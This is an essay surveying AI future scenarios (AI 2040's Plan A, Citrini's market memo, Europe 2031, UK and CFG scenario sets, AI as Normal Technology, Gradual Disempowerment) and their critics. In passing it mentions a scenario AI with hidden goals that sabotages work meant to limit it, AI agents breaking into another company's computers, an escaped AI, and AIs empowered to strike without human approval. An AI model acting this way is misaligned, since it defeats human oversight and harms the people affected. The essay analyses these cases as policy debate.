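In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who read a draft of *AI 2040*, describes a side effect that the authors had seen but, in his view, not solved. He compares them to people who halt a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with wooden buildings. The deal restrains software, but computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, companies could use all those chips at once to automate AI research.

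Davidson uses the team's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033 there have been two tenfold increases, which would make it 25 (5²) times faster. By 2040 there have been four, which would make it about 600 (5⁴) times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The result depends heavily on the estimate. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rough figure of three instead of five, and at that rate the explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Even that would give governments very little time to notice and agree on what to do.

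The deal then depends on whether a country would really destroy the data centres, and Davidson doubts that one would. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, but here the same fear could protect a country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal, China might hold back because it would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own.

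The division of computing power makes this worse for China. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also keeps a protected reserve equal to what it had before the deal, and China holds 8 percent of the total reserve while the United States holds 80 percent. If China carried out the threat, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild.

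Chinese leaders might still carry out the threat if they were convinced that a runaway AI would kill them too. Davidson argues that this conviction would have to last through changes of leader and years in which nothing went wrong. He suggests letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval, which would make the threat more believable but would also give AIs the power to start an attack.

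He would rather begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. A government that changed its mind could easily add chips later, but nobody would want to demolish thousands of data centres. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that smaller, cleverer models may reason in ways people cannot read. In *Plan A* (2026), a list of further work published the day after the scenario, Larsen accepts that such a version might be easier to enforce and invites someone to write it.

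How much the tinder matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. If the risk is closer to 10 percent, a plan that might turn a slow transition into a week-long one could do more harm than good. Davidson still supports the basic idea of a slowdown, and his objection is a good example of scrutiny from someone who didn't write the plan.

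### What outsiders could see

At the research organisation METR, Ajeya Cotra has tried to find out what AI companies are doing under the present rules. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, describes Cotra's months-long study of the risk that companies could lose control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance. Company lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and for months only a handful of METR's staff could see all the information. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without a blueprint, by asking the owner whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

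Under Plan A, outside scientists could look for themselves without needing to know beforehand what to look for. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to complain, could point out a dangerous experiment while it was still running. Kokotajlo adds that it would be much harder for a company to secretly train a chatbot to favour the company's preferred candidate.

Cotra nevertheless calls the proposal "a very tall order" because the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system built on independent auditors, who could work inside the companies. Her experience is the best evidence for this part of the plan because it concerns existing problems, some of which governments could fix without waiting for China.

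### Critics who reject the premise

Other critics see no reason to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to begin, because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making a 2026 model safe. Larsen replied that Plan A would let companies keep going until their models matched top human experts, and would begin the long pause then. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, accepted that Plan A was meant to prevent tyranny but called its controls on computing "profoundly authoritarian".

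Vitalik Buterin, who had criticised the ending of *AI 2027*, thinks the two camps' underlying disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. He is unsure himself, and suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of these occurred, both camps would become more open to a slowdown. Both could accept this, since sceptics expect the signs never to appear and those who are worried expect them soon.

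Freedman would recognise this as a coalition between people with different reasons. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could make them honour it, since people have rushed past supposed red lines before. A pandemic caused by an AI that had already escaped would also be a very late signal to slow down.

### A strategic narrative with a late first move

Like Freedman, the *AI 2040* team cites Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is essential. The team values what it learns by working out a plan, but does not expect the world to follow that plan.

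*AI 2040* also fits Freedman's idea of a strategic narrative more closely than *AI 2027* does, because its authors want it to come true. They write that if enough people advocate something good, "it can happen". The United States is the main character. The story offers something to countries such as India that would otherwise depend on American companies, to firms that are behind, and to anyone afraid of AI or the people who control it. The authors expect the leading companies to oppose the plan, although Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised its emphasis on openness.

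Freedman also argued that a narrative has to fit what its audience already believes. Kokotajlo said the team wrote about a race with China because "that's where D.C. is at". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the drafts, objected that this reinforces a harmful story. He would tell officials that nobody can win such a race, because the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo conceded "maybe he's right". A storyteller who accepts the audience's assumptions gets a hearing but may strengthen the beliefs that make the recommended deal so difficult.

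The plan's first move is its weakest part, and Freedman thinks a strategy should be strongest there. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he might regret that "basically" nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation is a more realistic beginning and would make a deal easier to reach. A reader who accepted the whole plan in July 2026 could have supported research on verification, but would otherwise have had to wait three years for the deal. The team seems to have tried to fill this gap. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

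Freedman would have more trouble with the ending. *AI 2040* covers fourteen years and finishes with people handing over control, which would leave them little strategy to make. Ngo wanted the team to remove every date after the deal, because the pace would depend on research and voters, which nobody can predict. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the plan for lacking dates. Both are probably right, but leaving out those dates would be closer to what the team can claim to know.

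The later chapters of *Plan A* leave more open than they seem to. Larsen says that the two countries could stay paused after January 2030 if they were not confident in their safeguards. One of the scenario's authors, replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, wrote that apart from transparency and the threat to destroy data centres, nations would "just have to muddle through". This is close to Freedman's idea of a script, which has a few fixed rules and plenty of room to improvise. Readers who remember only the title will miss this flexibility, as many did with *AI 2027*.

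### How likely is it?

Dave Friedman reports that the authors individually gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption, and estimated that a deal would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures give a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and it still works properly a decade later. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's defence that it is worth recommending what would actually be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. Alexander says the plan is meant as a floor, and that voters should ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere as good.

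Within weeks, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut that of Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 percent, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him on 3 August. The reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which Bernie Sanders later used to argue for a ban. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost, so Kokotajlo seems to have concluded mainly that some kind of slowdown was more likely. He was responding to a real event, so his revision doesn't show whether his story had influenced anyone else.

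### The calls to pace AI

On 28 July, nineteen days after *AI 2040* appeared, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, and he took this to mean that they no longer wanted Plan D. He mentioned that the letter came after the scenario but did not claim that the scenario had led to it.

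The order of events fits such an influence but is weak evidence for it, because the OpenAI incident happened in the same month and the employees could see for themselves how much of their companies' research AI was already doing. Showing that the scenario influenced the letter would require hearing from the people who drafted or signed it.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks,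 an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period is closer to Plan C than to Plan A. If companies built four much stronger models, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add eight to twelve months in total, compared with the ten years in *AI 2040*. But Congress could pass such a law without an agreement with China, so it would be the kind of early domestic step that Kokotajlo wished he had put in the story.

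The two proposals overlap most in letting outsiders see what companies are doing, but that is poor evidence that Amodei took the idea from the scenario. Before *AI 2040* came out, METR had tried an embedded assessment, with one employee who spent three weeks keeping the findings from his own manager, and Anthropic had taken part in METR's wider study of risk.

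## Scenarios for investors and for Europe

*AI 2040* depends on a deal between Washington and Beijing, so most of its readers can do little except argue for one. Two other scenarios from 2026 addressed people who had their own decisions to make. In February a small research firm described how AI could succeed and still ruin investors. In June eight authors warned European governments that the continent was about to lose control of its future.

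### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, in the middle of a crash. American unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak, according to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026). The idea came from co-author Alap Shah, who asked whether investors could lose money precisely because the optimists were right about AI.

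In the memo, AI agents become good enough to replace large numbers of office workers. People who lose their salaries spend less, so other companies sell less and save money by replacing more of their own staff with AI. Citrini calls this loop the "intelligence displacement spiral". Capital Brief's *Ghost stories* identifies the central mechanism as "Ghost GDP", which is output that appears in the national statistics but never comes back as household spending.

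The trouble then spreads to lenders. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, begins to falter, and the $13 trillion home mortgage market comes under threat. The memo titles one section "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets", according to Askwho Casts AI, which recorded an audio version. A loan to a software company and a mortgage to a lawyer both depend on skilled office work staying scarce and well paid, so they can fail together if it doesn't, even though they look like separate risks.

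Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The authors said they only meant to model a neglected possibility and hoped to prepare readers better for unlikely but severe losses. The memo ends by returning to February 2026, when there is still time to prepare. A day after publication, Invezz left out the disclaimer and ran a headline that had the S&P 500 "to drop 38%" by June 2028.

The main character is the investor. The memo gives no first step, but anyone who owns shares in the companies at risk can work out what to do. Freedman thinks a strategic narrative should work this way, although Citrini said it was not trying to make anyone act.

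### Did a story move the market?

Citrini published the memo on Sunday 22 February. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". It also noted that Wall Street had had several AI-related selloffs in the past year or so, over fears that included cheaper Chinese competition and a possible bubble. Investors were already nervous before they read the memo. American exchanges were also closed when the memo came out, so Monday's opening prices reflected everything that had happened over the weekend.

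The timing of the fall is some evidence that a memo like this can move the whole market, but it leaves plenty of room for doubt. As a rough illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it can. If it can, a fall that week is 90 percent likely. If it can't, shares still have a 40 percent chance of falling for other reasons. After seeing a fall, this person should raise their estimate from 50 percent to about 69 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.65).

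In November the broker Panmure Liberum told clients to sell all their shares, but global stocks rose, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Global stocks move upward despite shock warning from Panmure Liberum*. If stocks had fallen that day, the broker would probably have got some of the credit.

Better evidence would come from comparing the companies the memo describes as victims with similar companies it leaves out. If the first group's share prices fell much further, and no other news explained the gap, the memo would be the likely cause. Even then, the sellers need not have believed it, because a trader who thinks a story is nonsense may still sell, expecting others to take it seriously.

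A modest fall in share prices would have been rational even if investors thought the story was probably wrong. Suppose they had never considered a crash of this kind and, after reading the memo, saw a 5 percent chance of one that would cut share prices by 38 percent. Their expected loss would be 1.9 percent (0.05 × 38), so a fall of about that size would make sense. If they had already put the chance at 3 percent, the memo would justify a fall of less than 1 percent.

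### Where does the money go?

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm argued the real crisis was ignorance of "macro fundamentals", the basic workings of the whole economy.

The fundamental that most weakens the memo's scenario is that money a company saves on wages can still be spent or invested. Suppose companies replace workers and save $100, of which the workers would have spent $90. If the money goes to shareholders who spend only $40, consumer spending falls by $50. But if the companies or their shareholders put another $50 into data centres and factories, total spending is the same as before. Price cuts would also help by leaving customers with more to spend on other things. The spiral can therefore happen only if much of the saving is neither spent nor invested,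 and governments and central banks do too little in response.

Workers could still do badly. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker grew for decades while wages barely rose, which economic historians call "Engels' pause". AI could similarly leave many people worse off while the economy grows, even without the imagined financial collapse that made Citrini's memo famous.

Citrini said the memo was not a prediction, which protects the authors if unemployment never reaches 10 percent. This is a weaker defence against Citadel, because a scenario meant to prepare investors still has to describe something that could happen. Some professionals take the first half of the chain seriously. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a downside scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" in *Fog of war*, an economic outlook mainly about the conflict in Iran. It kept an older scenario, "AI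 and capex collapse", in which spending on AI dries up. Aberdeen did not say it got the idea for the new scenario from Citrini.

The memo's main figures are for June 2028, so nobody can check them yet. Its date for the market's peak seemed right for a while, because the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, set a record in October 2026 and by 5 November had fallen about 12 percent below it, according to The Next Web. But Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay, and whether politicians would slow the building of data centres. Those are fears that the AI business will disappoint, whereas shares in Citrini's story collapse because AI works too well.

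### A continent without leverage

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) turns from investors to politicians. The story, published on 11 June, runs to nearly 20,000 words. Daan Juijn directs research at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank. Judith Dada is a venture capitalist who advises the German government, and Michiel Bakker works at MIT and Google DeepMind. In Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the group calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration and thanks the writer Tom Chivers for turning "a dry scenario" into a story. They worked mostly in their free time and took no money from the AI industry.

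Maximilian Negele, another co-author, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that they chose fiction because they had written papers and talked to policymakers, but "nothing stuck". George Chesney turned to fiction in 1871 for much the same reason.

The story follows Caroline, a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously, and a friend who founded a start-up in Silicon Valley. The early chapters retell real events, and the invented events begin in August 2026. In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), France and Germany propose a law in 2027 requiring European AI for critical public services. Criminals then get hold of a powerful open model, and the organisations that have already switched to weaker European systems pay ransoms. In 2029 the United States rations its best AI by country and halves the computing power that most of Europe can rent from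 American companies. The EU tries to retaliate with trade measures, but too few governments vote for them.

A year later an American AI company is buying up struggling European carmakers and converting their plants into robot factories. By 2031 Europe's only remaining advantage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China, or decline alone.

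Europe is the main character, and the authors recommend that it first invest in energy, chips and data centres on a scale it has never attempted in peacetime. Because European companies cannot build fast enough, they would let American companies build there in return for guaranteed access to the best models. They also want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each of these has something the AI industry needs, and together they could bargain with Washington. The authors published these recommendations with their warning, whereas readers of *AI 2027* waited more than a year for recommendations. They say that voters will not accept years of disruption just to avoid something worse, and that Europe urgently needs a positive vision of AI, but they did not try to write one.

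### Two lucky days

Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, found that the story was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles. Juijn said that for many people "we said the quiet part out loud." On a later version of their website, the authors thank a communications specialist whose work was "instrumental" in reaching the right audiences.

They were also lucky that, two days after publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its latest Fable model. *Europe 2031* had placed this kind of restriction in 2029. Negele woke up to a phone full of messages saying the prediction had come true. He told Jahangir that it had come true sooner than the authors expected and in a different way. In the story, Washington rations AI because computing power is scarce, whereas in June it acted, as far as Negele could tell, partly over security and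 partly because of a quarrel with Anthropic.

The restriction followed *Europe 2031* about as closely as the fall in share prices followed Citrini's memo. Negele did not suggest that the story had caused the restriction, and it is hard to see how a story aimed at Brussels could have changed policy in Washington in two days. A market could plausibly react to a memo overnight, so the timing of the fall in share prices looks much more like cause and effect.

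Critics in Brussels responded quickly. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought it unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that copying the American model would be unsafe. Someone also wrote a satire, as Chesney's critics had. *Brussels 2031* describes a continent that "got it right", with every system assessed and every risk mitigated. Its web page counts the cookie banners Europeans have clicked since the reader arrived.

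The most thorough reply was Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, shares the frustration with European policy expressed in *Europe 2031* but thinks the story hides what its recommendations would require. *Europe 2031* calls for 15 percent of the world's AI computing power to be in Europe by 2031. By Kaltheuner's calculation, that means 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

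The investment pays off only if AI spreads through the economy within years, the best models stay well ahead of cheaper ones, and using them earns European companies more than the American owners charge. Kaltheuner notes that the lead had recently shrunk to three or four months on average. If good cheap models remain available, Europe would have paid a great deal for access it didn't need. *Europe 2031* dramatises the harm from ignoring a real danger, but leaves out what Europe would lose if it prepared and the danger never arrived.

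Kaltheuner also doubts that hosting American data centres would make Europe safer, since in the story Washington cuts Europe off when computing power runs short. Juijn answers that Europe could, in the worst case, switch off the power to the data centres there. Tom Davidson's doubt about the threats in *AI 2040* applies here too, since European hospitals and companies would depend on many of those machines. The threat would be stronger if the data centres mainly served American customers, but then they would do less for Europe's economy.

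### Minutes and years

An investor who read Citrini's memo on Sunday evening could sell on Monday morning without asking anyone. Before European governments can act, they need budgets, parliamentary approval and planning permission, and often the agreement of other governments. Most EU laws require the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

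A week before *Europe 2031* appeared, the Commission had proposed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Even if work had started at once, the expansion would have finished between 2031 and 2033, and the main story ends in March 2031. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) also gives a sense of the pace. More than 100 experts contributed advice at and around a meeting in April, and much of it was close to that of Juijn's group. The meeting took place before the story was published, so the resemblance does not show that the story influenced them. The report came out in July, and the next step was to sort the recommendations by priority.

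Opinion can change faster than policy. Kaltheuner attended many private meetings after the story came out and reports that within weeks European elites had gone from asking how to achieve sovereignty to asking how to get access to the best American models, whatever it took. This is first-hand evidence from someone who disliked the change. But the American restriction came in the same weeks and would have made access seem urgent even without the story.

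The difference in speed affects which parts of each story can come true because people believe it. Investors who sell can almost immediately cause the fall in share prices that ends the story in Citrini's memo, but they can't make AI agents good enough to replace office workers, which is how it begins. Selling might even delay such agents, because AI companies that find it harder to raise money will build fewer data centres. Lenders who read the memo could also become more careful while borrowers can still repay, which would make the later crisis milder. The fall in share prices also tends to correct itself, since anyone who thinks the fear is overdone can profit by buying.

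*Europe 2031* can prevent the future it describes only if many governments act together for years, so a few weeks of attention are unlikely to be enough. Its remedy could also bring that future about. If Europe rushed to build American data centres and the promised guarantees proved worthless, it would be poorer and as dependent as the story warns.

The readers who can respond fastest are the engineers, founders and investors Europe most needs to keep. Some of the authors' American colleagues already ask them why they don't move to California while they still can. The authors refuse to move, though Caroline moves there in the epilogue.

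## Accounts of AI without a single plot

Citrini's memo, *Europe 2031* and *AI 2027* each follow one main chain of events to a crisis. Other writers don't choose a single chain. British officials and a Brussels think tank have published several futures side by side. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over their own societies without anyone seizing power. Freedman warned that stories favour individuals over impersonal causes, and these accounts leave out most of the individuals.

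### Five futures for British officials

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, drew up its first AI scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five "critical uncertainties", which are very important factors that nobody can predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

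The team gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible scenarios. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five scenarios they considered most varied and informative.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*. It adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because a company can use a lot of AI without laying anyone off. Four of the five scenarios revise earlier ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

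| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | 2026 scenario | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Slow Burn | 1 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | Take-Off | 5 | 1 |

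Scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), but a capability score of 1 now represents much more capable AI than it used to. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030. The team dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because they no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

Take-Off has much in common with the race in *AI 2027*. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, China has nationalised its AI sector, an AI with hidden goals sabotages work that might limit it, and a memo is leaked. But Take-Off is one of five scenarios, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the office's forecast, whereas many people mistook the year in *AI 2027*'s title for a forecast.

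The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. This keeps officials from planning only for the one judged most likely, but it makes spending decisions harder. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10 percent, but officials have to get an estimate of that chance from somewhere else.

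### Why British policy is missing

The office wrote both sets of scenarios "policy off", meaning without any new action by the British government, because it wants officials to test their ideas against them. If a scenario already contained a strict AI law, an official testing a different law could not tell which law had produced the result.

The first set assumes that the government does nothing until 2030, which the office admits is implausible. This assumption makes the futures look grim, because the government doesn't respond to any of the problems. The office intended this in 2023 and left out any scenario that was largely benign. It later added Augmented Growth, which has an economic boom and stable employment, to give a more balanced picture.

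Augmented Growth also shows how hard it is to keep policy out of a scenario. Its AI is safe partly because the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on shared standards. The scenario therefore assumes that Britain made a policy decision to accept them.

The British government is therefore a reader of these scenarios rather than a character in them, and they do not describe its first move. The office suggests three ways to find one. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards from it, test a policy in all five futures, or ask how a shock would upset their plans. Freedman would be wary of working backwards from a distant goal. Testing a policy suits his approach better because it starts with something the government might do now.

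### Ten endings from 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used a similar method for *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether powerful models are free to download. Each factor has two possible outcomes, which gives 512 combinations (2⁹).

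CFG then removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not automated AI research. That rule removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts, none of whom worked in the industry. Like the British office, CFG gave no probabilities.

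The arithmetic makes the process look more neutral than it was. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible choice for a warning, but it makes counting the endings a misleading way to judge how dangerous open models are.

The set is not fully independent of *AI 2027* either. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the 20 experts, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for most years. Several sets of scenarios may agree partly because the same people advised on them.

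Unlike the British office, CFG includes government action in its scenarios. An international safety treaty is one of the nine factors, and in one ending the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. This makes the futures more believable but harder to use as a test.

CFG's prose also brings back the individuals that its method had removed. In one ending, a company called FrontierAI finishes a huge training run with poor results. Its chief executive makes an offhand comment about a possible "AI winter", and AI shares plunge. A chief executive's carelessness is not one of the nine factors. Describing events year by year required somebody to act, which supports Freedman's point that the bias comes with the narrative form. The British scenarios mostly avoid it by describing conditions in 2030 rather than how they came about, but they are duller to read.

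### Has either set changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the 2026 scenarios, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them, and used them to look for weaknesses in its strategies. The case study describes each step but mentions no policy that the department changed as a result.

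The department also dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, because it was willing to assume that advanced AI would arrive. If that assumption is wrong, a plan that works in the other three scenarios could still waste a great deal of money. Using varied scenarios is supposed to help planners find this kind of mistake.

The think tank CFG followed its scenarios with a list of twenty policies. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* argues that each policy would perform well in all five futures. CFG did put its scenarios to use here, but it wrote the futures, chose the policies and judged the results itself. *AI 2040* has the same weakness.

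There appears to be no public record of either set of scenarios changing a decision. Such an effect would be hard to see, since a good test may lead officials to abandon a bad idea before anyone outside hears of it. It would be stronger evidence if a minister or official explained that their department had rewritten a plan because it failed in one of the scenarios.

### AI as a normal technology

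The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan, who teaches at Princeton, and Kapoor, on 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI normal doesn't mean that it is trivial. They reject the idea, common to hopeful and fearful visions of AI, that it is like a separate species which may become superintelligent.

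The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor, and some people start using the product to make simple apps. In the last stage, people and organisations change how they work, which usually takes longest.

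Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt AI only as fast as people can change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories adopted electricity in a similar way. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. A better motor would not have sped this up much.

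This account has no leading character. Millions of people and organisations each decide a small part of the outcome, and AI companies are only some of them. The main policy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few people or organisations, because that creates a single point of failure. The air filters and secure software that Vitalik Buterin proposed in his reply to *AI 2027* are also resilience measures.

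### Eleven agreements with *AI 2027*

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. Two months later, they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a July workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

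*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement published in Asterisk, has eleven points. The two groups that wrote it agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies build and deploy such AI within a decade, things will not be normal at all. They disagree about when that will happen. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years.

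The agreements on policy matter more. Both groups want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They would strengthen whistleblower protections and keep current AIs from autonomously controlling critical systems. They also want governments to watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

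The joint statement illustrates Freedman's emphasis on the first move, because the two groups that wrote it tell incompatible stories about 2035 but can support the same law now. They still disagree about what such a law could achieve. The *AI 2027* group thinks other safeguards will fail against superhuman AI unless researchers also learn to prevent misalignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on preventing misalignment.

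### How the argument stands after 2026

All six authors expected that in early 2029 AIs would still "not be able to independently discover new science", a prediction that now looks wrong. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and more AI proofs followed, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). Both groups, including the one people usually accuse of exaggerating, underestimated how soon AI would produce original results.

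The evidence is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which concerns how quickly AI spreads. According to the Government Office for Science, the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The share of British businesses using AI only slightly more than doubled from late 2023, to about one in four, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms used it. Task length and business adoption are different measures, but Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a gap that large.

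Individuals have adopted AI much faster than organisations have. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users to 800 million in under two years, over four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions grew after reaching the same size. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, still calls the way people are taking up AI thoroughly normal and even boring. Adoption can be both fast and normal, because a person can ask a chatbot for a recipe without an institution such as a hospital having to reorganise.

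It is hard to say what evidence would count against the essay. Interest in it surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange because their thesis never depended on one model being weak. By the same reasoning, a brilliant model does not refute it. They have described their worldview as almost tautological. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

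That condition could make the theory compatible with almost any surprise. But in the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They have also acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The theory is therefore testable, although the result may come too late for anyone who relied on it.

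### Losing influence a little at a time

Narayanan and Kapoor find slow change reassuring because it gives people time to adapt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow change could still end in catastrophe. It contends that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, people lose leverage they may never have noticed they had.

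The losses can reinforce one another. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters, and a company that no longer needs staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying. Some oil-rich states, which can pay their bills without taxing their citizens much, are a partial precedent. Nobody has to intend any of this, and every AI involved may be doing what its owner asked. A manager who keeps people checking every decision may lose business to a competitor who doesn't.

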